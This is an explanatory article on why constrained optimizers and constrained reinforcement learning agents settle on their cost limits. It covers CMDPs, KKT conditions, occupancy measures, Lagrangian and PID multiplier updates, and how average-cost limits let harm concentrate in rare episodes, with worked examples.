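# Why constrained optimizers and constrained reinforcement learning agents settle on constraint boundaries

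## What is a constrained agent, and what does its limit count?

Constrained optimization is the search for the best option within a stated limit. Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error on a numerical reward. In the constrained version, the agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping a second number, its cost, under a limit. Designers use the cost to count whatever they want to avoid, such as collisions, overheating or harmful answers. An optimizer usually uses up its whole limit, because it could almost always use any remainder to get a little more of what it maximizes. An agent can also keep its average cost under the limit while most of the harm falls in a few cases, and how bad those cases can get depends on what the limit counts.

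### A driver and a speed limit

A driver with 300 km of motorway ahead wants to arrive as early as possible. Arriving early is the *objective*, and the speed limit of 100 km/h is a *constraint*. A speed is *feasible* if it breaks no constraint, so here any speed up to 100 km/h is feasible. A driver who does 90 has 10 km/h of *slack*, the unused part of the limit. At exactly 100 there is no slack, so the constraint is *active* and the driver is on the constraint boundary. The fuel tank imposes a constraint too, but if a full tank lasts 600 km, half of it is slack on arrival. A higher speed limit would get the driver there sooner, but a bigger tank would not.

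If the police replace the roadside radar with two cameras that time the car from one end of the motorway to the other, the limit is still 100 km/h but now applies to the car's average speed. The driver can cover the first 150 km at 150 km/h and the remaining 150 km at 75 km/h and stay legal, because the whole trip takes exactly three hours.

### From single choices to policies

An agent chooses a series of actions by following a *policy*. For every state the agent may be in, the policy gives either the action to take or the probabilities of taking each of several actions. An *episode* is one complete run of the task. At each step the agent collects some reward and some cost, which are counted separately. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, work partly with simulated running robots, whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot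 moves faster than a set speed and 0 if it does not.

Write R for the total reward of an episode and C for its total cost. Both vary from one episode to the next, because the starting state varies, the policy may randomize, and the same action can have different results. The standard model, the *constrained Markov decision process* or CMDP, therefore works with their expected values. It looks for the policy π that solves

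$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most the budget d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Without the condition on cost, the formula describes an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget, and a person picks the budgets.

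Feasibility here is a property of policies. The constraint limits only the expected cost, so no single episode satisfies or violates it, however high its cost.

### Why keep cost apart from reward?

The usual reference for the model is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one of these and keeps the others within limits. In radio transmission, a typical case, full power gets messages through soonest, so Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) minimized delay subject to limits on power. Safety later became a main use, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for agents that learn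 by trial and error.

An alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and train on the resulting score. Ray and colleagues see two problems with this. A designer who knows which level of safety is needed cannot work out the right penalty before training: too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine (the multiplier, written λ) until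 the car meets that rate. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, add that tuning such weights by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

None of this helps if the cost measures the wrong thing. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only replaces the problem of writing a correct reward with that of writing a correct cost. Ray and colleagues take this criticism seriously, but reply that people can teach an agent a cost from examples just as they can teach it a reward. They add that a cost probably carries over better between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This seems right, though it is a conjecture, as they acknowledge.

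I find their defence of the threshold itself weaker.

They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold d belongs there. This fits a temperature rating but fits their own benchmark badly, because cost there counts unsafe contacts and, as they say themselves, a lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. It hardly matters that an agent ends up exactly at d if costs up to d are harmless, but if d is a compromise, every unit of cost up to it is still harm.

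There is also a theoretical reason for keeping the constraint separate from the reward. The 2020 essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that no single reward on the same states and actions can, in general, replace a constraint. Its example has two states, left and right, and two scores, an objective and a second score whose average must not fall below zero. On the left the agent can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move right, which scores +1 on the objective and −1 on the second score. On the right it can only stay, which scores +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and 80% of episodes start on the left. If the agent always moves, the second score averages −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the policy is infeasible. If it never moves, the policy is feasible and the objective averages 0.2. If it moves one time in four, the objective averages 0.4 and the second score averages exactly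 zero, and no feasible policy does better.

So the best policy has to randomize, and a single reward cannot enforce that. With one reward, mixing two actions is optimal only when both are equally good, and then always moving is also optimal. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives the same negative result for a wider class of goals that includes CMDPs.

What the agent may do in the left state depends on how often episodes start on the right. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the agent may move a quarter of the time. If 50% start there, it may always move, and if all of them do, it may never move. The left state and the action are the same in all three cases, but the rest of the average differs.

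### The same number on three different counts

A CMDP's budget applies to an average over episodes, but a limit can also apply to the total of each episode or to each step. For the running robots, Tetteh and Fleming use d = 25, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost of 0 or 1 per step. A limit of 25 on the average allows some episodes to have more than 25 costly steps, while the same limit on each episode's total does not.

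| What the limit of 25 applies to | Condition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The average over episodes | Expected C at most 25 | One episode in forty above the set speed from start to finish, if the other thirty-nine cost nothing |
| Each episode's total | C at most 25 in every episode | Up to 25 steps above the set speed in any episode, never 26 |
| Each step | Cost at most 25 at every step | Everything, since no step costs more than 1 |

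Tetteh and Fleming give a milder example of what a limit on average cost allows. A policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10. This is well within the budget of 25, even though one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

When d = 0, limits on average, per-episode and per-step cost are equivalent. Cost is never negative, so if its average is zero, costly episodes and costly steps have probability zero. How the permitted cost may be spread over cases matters only when d is above zero. *E²CFD* (2024), a paper on designing cost functions with language models, lists this zero-violation requirement alongside the ordinary budget and a stricter kind of limit that must hold at every moment with near certainty.

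Discounting also changes the meaning of d. Many definitions of the CMDP multiply a cost incurred t steps into the episode by γ^t, where γ is just below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.25 per step reaches a discounted total of 25. Without discounting, a total of 25 over 1,000 steps allows only 0.025 per step, a tenth as much. Tetteh and Fleming note that the programs they test learn from discounted totals but are evaluated on undiscounted ones.

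Real systems often need more than one of these kinds of limit at once. Zadorojniy and Shwartz's transmitter has limits on both average and peak power, and neither can replace the other. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of drones that relay network traffic. They must avoid collisions in every state, while a bound on delay may apply statistically over a window of time. Researchers have also limited the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold (a chance constraint) and the average cost of the worst share of cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). All of these limits can use the same cost signal. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks built by Ray and colleagues, the environment reports a cost at each step, the algorithm determines the kind of limit, and the designer sets the threshold.

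### The job example

A small invented example lets us compare these limits by hand. An agent handles a stream of jobs of three kinds. Each job is one episode with one decision, so a per-step limit and a per-episode limit are equivalent. The agent can always do a job the safe way, for reward 0 and cost 0. It can also take a shortcut, and jobs of kind C offer a second, harsher shortcut.

| Kind of job | Share of jobs | Shortcut | Reward | Cost |
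|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | ordinary | 1 | 2 |
| B | 30% | ordinary | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10% | ordinary | 40 | 20 |
| C | 10% | harsher | 41 | 200 |

The 10% in the last two rows is the same tenth of the jobs; on each of them the agent picks one option.

Without a limit, the agent considers only reward. A shortcut earns more reward than the safe way on every kind of job, and on C the harsher shortcut earns 41, compared with 40 for the ordinary one. The average reward per job is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 41 = 5.6, and the average cost is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 200 = 22.1.

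Kind C accounts for 20 of that 22.1. With the ordinary shortcut on C, the agent would average a reward of 5.5 at a cost of 4.1, so the harsher shortcut adds 18 to the average cost for only 0.1 more reward. An agent without a limit still takes the harsher shortcut, since cost plays no part in its choice. A budget of 25 on the average cost per job would not change this, because the policy is feasible with 2.9 to spare, even though one job in ten costs 200.

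## Why is the best permitted choice usually at the limit?

A driver doing 90 where the limit is 100 could do 91, arrive sooner and still be legal, so 90 is not the best legal speed. The same is true of any speed below 100, even 99.9. At 100, the driver could arrive sooner only by breaking the limit.

This improvement argument works wherever cost changes gradually. If a choice leaves slack, every small enough change to it is also permitted, so the choice can be best only if none of those changes raises the reward. The reward must therefore have a peak at that choice. Such peaks are uncommon below real limits, partly because people seldom set limits that an optimizer would stay under anyway.

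### Chairs and stools

A workshop earns 3 on each chair and 2 on each stool. Its machines can make 4 pieces a day in total, and it can sell at most 3 chairs and at most 3 stools. With x chairs and y stools, its problem is

$$\max\ 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 4,\quad x \le 3,\quad y \le 3,\quad x, y \ge 0 .$$

This is a *linear program* because the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of the variables. The feasible plans fill a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3), which earn 0, 9, 11, 9 and 6. The best corner, (3, 1), uses all the machine capacity and all the demand for chairs, and leaves a slack of 2 in the demand for stools.

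To see that no other plan beats 11, split the profit into pieces that match the limits:

$$3x + 2y = 2\,(x + y) + 1 \cdot x + 0 \cdot y \ \le\ 2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 3 = 11 .$$

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are prices on machine capacity, chair demand and stool demand. Border (2020) explains in *Linear Programming* that every linear program has a *dual*, the problem of finding the prices that give the lowest such ceiling. No price may be negative, and the prices must cover the profit on each product, so the capacity and chair-demand prices must add up to at least 3, and the capacity and stool-demand prices to at least 2. If a plan's profit equals the ceiling, the plan and the prices are both optimal. Border remarks that most other optimization techniques don't come with a built-in proof of optimality like this.

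The prices also measure how much more the workshop would earn if a limit were loosened by one unit. With capacity for 5 pieces, it makes 3 chairs and 2 stools and earns 13, which is 2 more. If instead it could sell 4 chairs, it would make only chairs and earn 12, which is 1 more. Being able to sell a fourth stool would change nothing. These values hold only over a range. The price of capacity is 3 below a capacity of 3, where the workshop makes only chairs, then 2 up to a capacity of 6, and 0 beyond that, because the workshop already sells all it can.

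The workshop's best plan is a corner, meaning a feasible point that is not a weighted average of two other feasible points. Suppose some best plan is not a corner, so that it lies between two other feasible plans. Because profit is linear, its profit is the same weighted average of theirs. Neither can earn more than the best, so both must earn exactly as much. The workshop can then move along the line through them without losing profit until it reaches another limit. It can repeat this until there is no line left to move along, which means it has reached a corner. The lecture notes *Solutions of Linear Programs* use this argument to prove that a feasible linear program whose objective cannot grow without bound has an optimum at a corner.

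Other plans may be equally good. If chairs and stools both earned 2, every plan between (1, 3) and (3, 1) would earn 8, but all of them would still be on the capacity limit. The notes extend the corner result to convex objectives, where each extra unit earns at least as much as the one before. An objective with diminishing returns can instead peak inside the permitted region.

### The multiplier as a price

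When the objective and costs are curved, the general tool is the four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. In these conditions, f(x) is the objective, g_i(x) is the i-th cost, d_i is its limit and λ_i is its multiplier.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | $g_i(x) \le d_i$ | No cost exceeds its limit |
| Nonnegative prices | $\lambda_i \ge 0$ | A looser limit never lowers the best achievable reward |
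| Complementary slackness | $\lambda_i\,(d_i - g_i(x)) = 0$ | A limit with slack has price zero, and a limit with a positive price has no slack |
| Balance | $\nabla f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x)$ | A small change gains exactly as much reward as the cost it adds is worth at these prices |

*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, states the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimization, which flips the sign in the balance condition. The improvement argument follows from complementary slackness and the balance condition. If every limit has slack, every multiplier is zero, so the gradient of the objective must also be zero, as it is at a smooth peak.

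The objective −(x − 5)² peaks at x = 5, so under the limit x ≤ 3 the best choice is x = 3. The slope of the objective there is 4, and the constrained quantity, x, has slope 1, so the Lagrange multiplier λ is 4. Loosening the limit to 3.1 raises the best value from −4 to −3.61, a gain of 0.39, which is close to the estimate of 0.4 from multiplying λ by the change of 0.1. If the limit is x ≤ 7 instead, the best choice is x = 5. The limit then has a slack of 2, so λ = 0, and moving it to 8 or 6 doesn't change the best choice or its value.

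The multiplier λ gives the exact rate of gain or loss only for small changes to a limit. For larger changes, Boyd and Vandenberghe show that loosening a limit by u gains at most λu, and tightening it by u loses at least λu. In the example, λ is 4, but moving the limit from 3 to 4 gains only 3, and moving it from 3 to 2 loses 5. Anyone who uses λ to estimate the loss from a stricter safety limit will therefore tend to underestimate it.

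The conditions also give a quick way to reject a wrong answer, as the lecture slides *The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Programming* show. At the plan (1, 3), chair demand has slack, so its price is zero. The workshop makes some of both products, so the prices must match both profits exactly. Matching the chair profit requires a capacity price of 3, and matching the stool profit then requires a stool demand price of −1. Prices cannot be negative, so the plan is not optimal, and the workshop would gain by making fewer stools.

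For convex problems (concave objective, convex constraint functions), a point that meets all four conditions is optimal. The converse can fail without a further assumption, usually *Slater's condition*, that some choice is strictly within every limit. For example, if we maximize x subject to x² ≤ 0, only x = 0 is feasible. There the objective has slope 1 and the constraint function has slope 0, so no finite multiplier can balance them. Loosening the limit to a small u > 0 permits x = √u, so the gain per unit of loosening is 1/√u, which grows without bound as u shrinks. Border points out that linear programs don't need Slater's condition, which matters here because a constrained agent's problem can be rewritten as a linear program.

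### How often an agent does what

The rewriting takes some care because a policy's reward and cost are not linear in its action probabilities. Suppose a robot can enter a room once per episode and drive fast or slowly inside it. A cautious policy enters in 10% of episodes and drives slowly, while a bold one always enters and drives fast. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that enters in 55% of episodes and drives fast on half of those visits, or in 27.5% of episodes. That is well below 50%, the midpoint of the two original policies' rates of fast driving.

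A coin flip before each episode does reach the midpoint. If the robot follows the bold policy for the whole episode on heads and the cautious one on tails, it drives fast in 50% of episodes and slowly in 5%. A single policy can match these frequencies without the coin by entering in 55% of episodes and, once inside, driving fast with probability 50/55.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the full list of such frequencies, one for each pair of a state s and an action a. With a discount factor γ, each entry is

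$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a) .$$

Expected discounted reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of ρ(s, a) times the pair's reward, divided by 1 − γ. Expected discounted cost is calculated the same way, with costs in place of rewards. In the job example, each episode is one decision, so the frequencies are shares of jobs. An agent that takes the shortcut on a third of kind B jobs has a frequency of 0.1 for the pair (kind B, shortcut), which adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to its average reward.

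Not every list of frequencies is achievable. The traffic through each state must equal the traffic that starts there plus the traffic that arrives from other states:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') ,$$

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P gives the chance of moving from one state to the next. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) prove that the nonnegative lists that satisfy these equations are exactly the ones that some policy produces. To recover the policy, divide each ρ(s, a) by the total for its state, as in the ten-out-of-eleven calculation.

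Since all the conditions are linear, the achievable lists form a solid with flat faces, called a *polytope*. Its corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. By the corner result, some deterministic policy is therefore optimal when there is no cost limit. A budget on expected cost adds another linear condition, which cuts through the polytope and creates new corners that generally belong to policies that randomize. With L constraints, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the optimal policy randomizes in up to L states. This matches the two-state example with the left and right positions, which had one constraint and a best policy that randomized in one state.

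### The boundary theorem for agents

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to prove that every best feasible policy has an expected cost of exactly d, the limit, if at least one policy is feasible and every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a discounted cost, and it considers all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

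The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some best feasible policy has reward r and cost c below d. Take any policy that is best without the limit, with reward r′ and cost c′ above d.

1. The reward r′ is strictly higher than r. If the two were equal, the policy with slack would itself be best without the limit, and it is feasible, which the second condition rules out.
2. Mix the two occupancy measures, with weight w on the unlimited policy and 1 − w on the one with slack. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, so some policy produces the mix.
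3. Reward and cost are linear in the frequencies, so the new policy has reward r + w(r′ − r) and cost c + w(c′ − c).
4. The reward exceeds r for every w above zero. The cost stays within d as long as w ≤ (d − c)/(c′ − c), and this bound is positive because c is below d.

So a small enough w gives a feasible policy with a higher reward, and the policy with slack was not the best after all.

In the job example, suppose that the budget is 2.3 and the agent takes the ordinary shortcut on every kind C job and does everything else the safe way. Its average reward is 4.0 and its average cost is 2.0. The unlimited policy has reward 5.6 and cost 22.1, so w can be as large as 0.3/20.1, or one in 67. If the agent follows the unlimited policy on one job in 67, its average cost rises to exactly 2.3 and its average reward to about 4.02. This gain is tiny, but it is enough for the proof. Using the spare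 0.3 to take the shortcut on a third of kind B jobs instead would raise the average reward to 4.3.

Fan and colleagues present the result as a well-known consequence of the linear program, which goes back to Altman's book, and use it to motivate a new training algorithm. The proof requires only a convex set of frequencies and linear reward and cost, so it also applies outside their setting. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) explains that tasks with a fixed number of steps have both properties, with a separate list of frequencies for each step. Paternain and colleagues rely on the same two properties for continuous states and actions.

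They use the mixing argument to compare budgets. Take the best policy for a budget of 2 and the best policy for a budget of 4. An even mix of the two costs at most 3 and earns the average of their rewards, so the best policy for a budget of 3 earns at least as much. It follows that the best reward, as a function of the budget, is concave, and λ can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows. In the job example it falls in steps:

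| Budget on average cost | What a little more budget pays for | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | Ordinary shortcuts on more kind C jobs | 40/20 = 2 |
| 2.0 to 2.9 | Shortcuts on more kind B jobs | 3/3 = 1 |
| 2.9 to 4.1 | Shortcuts on more kind A jobs | 1/2 |
| 4.1 to 22.1 | Harsher shortcuts in place of ordinary ones on kind C | 1/180 |
| Above 22.1 | Nothing | 0 |

For any budget up to 22.1, the best policy uses all of it, however little reward the last units add. With a budget of 10, it earns a reward of 5.53, of which the last 5.9 units of cost contribute about 0.03. A policy that did without those units would lose 0.6% of the reward and leave more than half the budget unused. An agent reaching the limit is therefore no evidence that the last part of the budget added much reward.

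### When the best policy leaves slack

The most obvious exception is when the unlimited best policy is feasible. With a budget of 25 on the jobs, for example, λ is zero and 2.9 stays unused. The condition requires every unlimited best policy to be infeasible because one may be feasible when another is not. If the harsher shortcut on kind C had a reward of 40 instead of 41, it would tie with the ordinary one. A policy without harsher shortcuts would then earn the highest possible reward, 5.5, at a cost of 4.1. Under a budget of 10, that policy is optimal and leaves 5.9 unused, even though another unlimited best policy costs 22.1.

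When the reward has a peak inside the limit, the best single choice may leave slack that a randomized policy can use. Suppose the reward peaks at 10 when x = 2, falls, and then climbs to a higher peak of 20 at x = 10. If x may never exceed 4, the best choice is x = 2, which leaves slack even though the best unconstrained choice is far outside the limit. If 4 is instead a limit on the average of x, the agent can choose x = 10 a quarter of the time and x = 2 otherwise. Its average x is then exactly 4 and its average reward is 12.5, but x is far above 4 in a quarter of cases.

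Agents that cannot randomize may have to leave some of the budget unused. In the job example with a budget of 2.3, an agent that must treat all jobs of one kind alike can take the ordinary shortcut on kind C, which uses 2.0. Adding kind B would use another 0.9 and kind A another 1.2, so neither fits into the remaining 0.3. Taking shortcuts on A and B but not C would use 2.1, which is closer to the limit, but would earn only 1.5 instead of 4.0. This is a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit.

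The difference also affects computing time. Linear programming finds the best randomized policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows (McMahan, 2024, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). McMahan's algorithm gets close to the best deterministic policy in reasonable time. He thinks this is worth the effort because randomized policies can behave undesirably, such as by making a self-driving car change lanes at random.

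How much a ban on randomizing reduces reward depends on the problem. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compares randomized and deterministic policies on test problems in which the agent sees its state imperfectly. With a fixed number of steps, the deterministic policies did almost as well on all but two of the problems. On one of those two, the loss was smaller when the number of steps was unlimited, and in most instances the ban made a negligible difference.

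Banning randomization sometimes makes no difference to what an agent can achieve. If the starting state and every later state vary continuously, so that no single state has positive probability, deterministic policies achieve everything that randomized ones do, according to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024). In the job example, a deterministic agent had to treat all kind B jobs alike because it could not tell them apart. If it could see each job's exact arrival time, and jobs arrived evenly, it could take the shortcut only on kind B jobs that came in during the first twenty minutes of each hour, and so use up the remaining 0.3 without any randomness.

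Real agents' policies are neural networks of a fixed form, so the agents choose from a narrower set than "all policies". Fan and colleagues prove that the boundary result still holds if this set contains a policy exactly as good as the best of all policies. Some common forms may not include such a policy. Many control agents draw each action from a single bell curve around a mean that the network computes. No single bell curve puts weight on 2 and on 10 but almost none in between, so in the example with two peaks such an agent may do best by staying near 2, with slack in the constraint.

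Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε in each state, the resulting frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, and a flexible enough network can make the loss of reward as small as one likes. But a nearly optimal policy need not be close to the limit unless λ is large. By the bound on tightening, a policy with slack s earns at least λs less than the best, so a policy that falls short by 0.03 has a slack of at most 0.03/λ. In the job example, that is 0.03 at a budget of 2.3, where λ is 1, and 5.4 at a budget of 10, where λ is 1/180.

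Training can also stop before it reaches the best policy. Fan and colleagues work out when a partly trained agent with slack can gain by using more of its budget. The answer depends on two gradients, the directions in which small changes to the network's parameters raise reward and cost fastest. If they point partly the same way, a small step that uses up a share β of the slack raises the reward by approximately

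$$\beta \times \text{slack} \times \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2} ,$$

where g_r and g_c are the reward and cost gradients. At a best policy on the boundary, the fraction equals λ, so it acts as a local price. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the fraction is negative and spending more in this way lowers the reward, even if a much better policy lies on the boundary elsewhere. Being feasible gives a training method no reason to move closer to the limit, and two established methods that Fan and colleagues ran for comparison settled well inside it on a simulated navigation task.

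## How does Lagrangian training bring an agent to its limit?

Slack alone does not move an agent towards its limit, but the most common method of training constrained agents does. It puts a price λ on cost and lowers the price for as long as the agent leaves part of its budget unused. At a given price, the agent's score is the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - d\big) .$$

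A policy pays λ for each unit of expected cost above the budget d and earns a credit of λ for each unit below it. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and change the policy so that L goes up. Since λd does not depend on the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the new policy's average cost Ĉ and update the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\} .$$

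The Lagrange multiplier rises when the measured cost is above the limit d and falls when it is below, with a step size η that the designer chooses. The multiplier never goes below zero, because a negative value would reward the agent for causing cost. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, relatively small code changes turn PPO, a widely used training algorithm, into a constrained version.

The multiplier λ stops changing only if the cost equals the limit d, or if λ is zero and the cost is at or below d. This is complementary slackness. If the limit reduces the reward the agent can earn, λ can settle only when the cost equals d. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the limit as a setpoint, the value that a controller should maintain. Just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room is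 at 18, the update lowers the penalty on cost when a policy is safer than the limit requires.

### The jobs with a budget of 2.3

At price λ, a shortcut is worth taking if its reward is more than λ times its cost. An agent that finds the best policy at each price therefore behaves as follows:

| Price λ | Shortcuts the agent takes | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | None | 0 | 0 |
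| 1 to 2 | C | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | B and C | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1/180 to 0.5 | A, B and C | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Below 1/180 | A, B and the harsher one on C | 22.1 | 5.6 |

Suppose the budget is 2.3, the step size is 0.1 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 3. At first the agent does every job the safe way, at zero cost, so the multiplier falls by 0.23 per round. After five rounds it is 1.85, and the agent starts taking the shortcut on kind C. This raises its cost to 2.0, which is still 0.3 under the budget, so the multiplier keeps falling, now by 0.03 per round. After another 29 rounds it is 0.98, and the agent starts taking the shortcut on kind B as well. The jobs haven't changed, and the agent takes more shortcuts only because it had budget left.

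With B and C, the cost is 2.9, which raises the multiplier to 1.04, and the agent drops B again. Two rounds at a cost of 2.0 each bring the multiplier back to 0.98, and the cycle repeats. The costs of 2.9, 2.0 and 2.0 average exactly 2.3, though no single round has a cost of 2.3. The average reward is 4.3, the best possible for this limit.

Lagrangian training meets the budget on average because the multiplier accumulates any excess. Each update adds η times the current excess over the budget to the multiplier, so after K rounds the excesses sum to at most (λ_K − λ_0)/η, where λ_0 is the first multiplier and λ_K the latest. If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as K grows, but individual rounds can still be far from the budget.

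The step size for λ affects how the agent reaches its limit. Many algorithms start with λ at zero, which gives a cost of 22.1 in the first round. With a step size of 0.1, λ then jumps to 1.98, and the agent spends 33 rounds under its budget while λ drifts down. With a step size of 0.01, λ doesn't overshoot, but the agent exceeds its budget in each of the first 101 rounds. Stooke and colleagues note the same problem in the theory. Proofs that Lagrangian training converges have relied on updating λ more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

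### Oscillation and how to damp it

Real training doesn't jump to the best policy at every new price. It changes the policy a little each round, and this gives a different kind of oscillation. Suppose the agent always takes the ordinary shortcut on kind C, never takes the one on kind A, and takes the one on a share x of kind B jobs. Its cost is 2.0 + 0.9x, and raising x by one unit raises the Lagrangian by 0.9(1 − λ). If x follows this gradient and the price follows the excess cost at rate α, then

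$$\dot x = 0.9\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(0.9x - 0.3), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ddot x = -0.81\,\alpha\,\big(x - \tfrac13\big) .$$

The dots stand for rates of change over training. The last equation describes a weight on a spring without friction, so the share x swings around one third, and the cost around 2.3, for as long as training lasts. The price rises while cost is above the budget, so it peaks when cost has fallen back to 2.3, a quarter of a cycle after cost peaked.

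Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag on a task in Safety Gym with a cost limit of 200, where cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They recognized it as typical of a badly tuned *integral controller*, a device that reacts only to the accumulated error. Their remedy comes from control engineering. A PID controller reacts to the accumulated error (I), but also to the present error (P) and to how fast the error is changing (D). If e_k is the excess cost in round k, the simplest version sets the price to

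$$\lambda_k = \max\Big\{0,\ K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big\} .$$

In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds −0.81β times the speed of x, which acts as friction, so the swings die out. The derivative term reacts before the cost crosses the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. On the task with the limit of 200, the full controller damped the oscillations and violated the limit far less.

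The PID controller has three coefficients to tune. *CSPO* (2026) describes a common version that also divides the agent's score by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not make the policy updates too large, and lists the extra settings as its drawback. *LOCU* (2026) tried several sets of coefficients on a task with more than one constraint and found that only a narrow range followed the limits fairly steadily. The robustness that Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint may therefore weaken when several constraints apply to the same policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes the trouble to changes in how the policy responds to λ as it learns, and replaces the PID rule with one that continually estimates this disturbance and compensates for it.

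Damping also helps only if the agent's behaviour changes gradually with the Lagrange multiplier. The agent in the table has a cost of 2.9 when the multiplier is just below 1 and 2.0 when it is just above 1, so its cost is never 2.3, however steadily a controller holds the multiplier near 1.

### The right price does not pick the policy

A multiplier of 1 is nevertheless the right one, because it gives the lowest ceiling on the reward of feasible policies. Let D(λ) be the highest Lagrangian score of any policy at multiplier λ. A feasible policy scores at least its own reward, because the Lagrangian adds λ times any unused budget. So D(λ) is a ceiling on the reward of every feasible policy, like the ceilings from the workshop's prices. For the jobs with a budget of 2.3, the ceiling is 5.6 at λ = 0, 4.45 at λ = 1.5, and 4.3 at λ = 1. No other λ gives a ceiling below 4.3, which is also the best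 feasible reward.

The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that minimizes the upper bound D, and the *duality gap* is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible reward. The slope of D at any multiplier is d minus the cost of the best policy for that multiplier, so the multiplier update is a step downhill on D. Since D is convex, the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

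Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly within every limit, even though expected reward is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities. The proof uses the mixing argument, which shows that the curve of best reward against budget is concave. Each multiplier λ corresponds to a straight line of slope λ that rests on top of this curve, and the ceiling is the height of the line at the budget d. If the curve has no dents, some line touches it at d, so the gap is zero. If there is a dent at d, every line passes above it, and the gap is the distance from the curve to the lowest line. The curve for the agent that has to treat all jobs of one kind alike has a dent at a budget of 2.3, where its best reward is 4.0 and the lowest ceiling is 4.3.

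A zero duality gap means that training can find the right multiplier and the best achievable reward, but not necessarily the best policy. At a multiplier of 1, the shortcut on a kind B job earns a reward of 3 and incurs a penalty of 3, so the score is the same however often the agent takes it. The best feasible policy takes the shortcut on a third of these jobs, but a learner with the exact multiplier could equally take it on all of them, at an average cost of 2.9, or on none.

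Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) why this should be common. With a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the agent maximizes a single reward, and as in the example with the left and right states, randomizing is then never the only best choice. So if every best policy for the constrained problem randomizes, at least two policies must tie for the top score at the right multiplier, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

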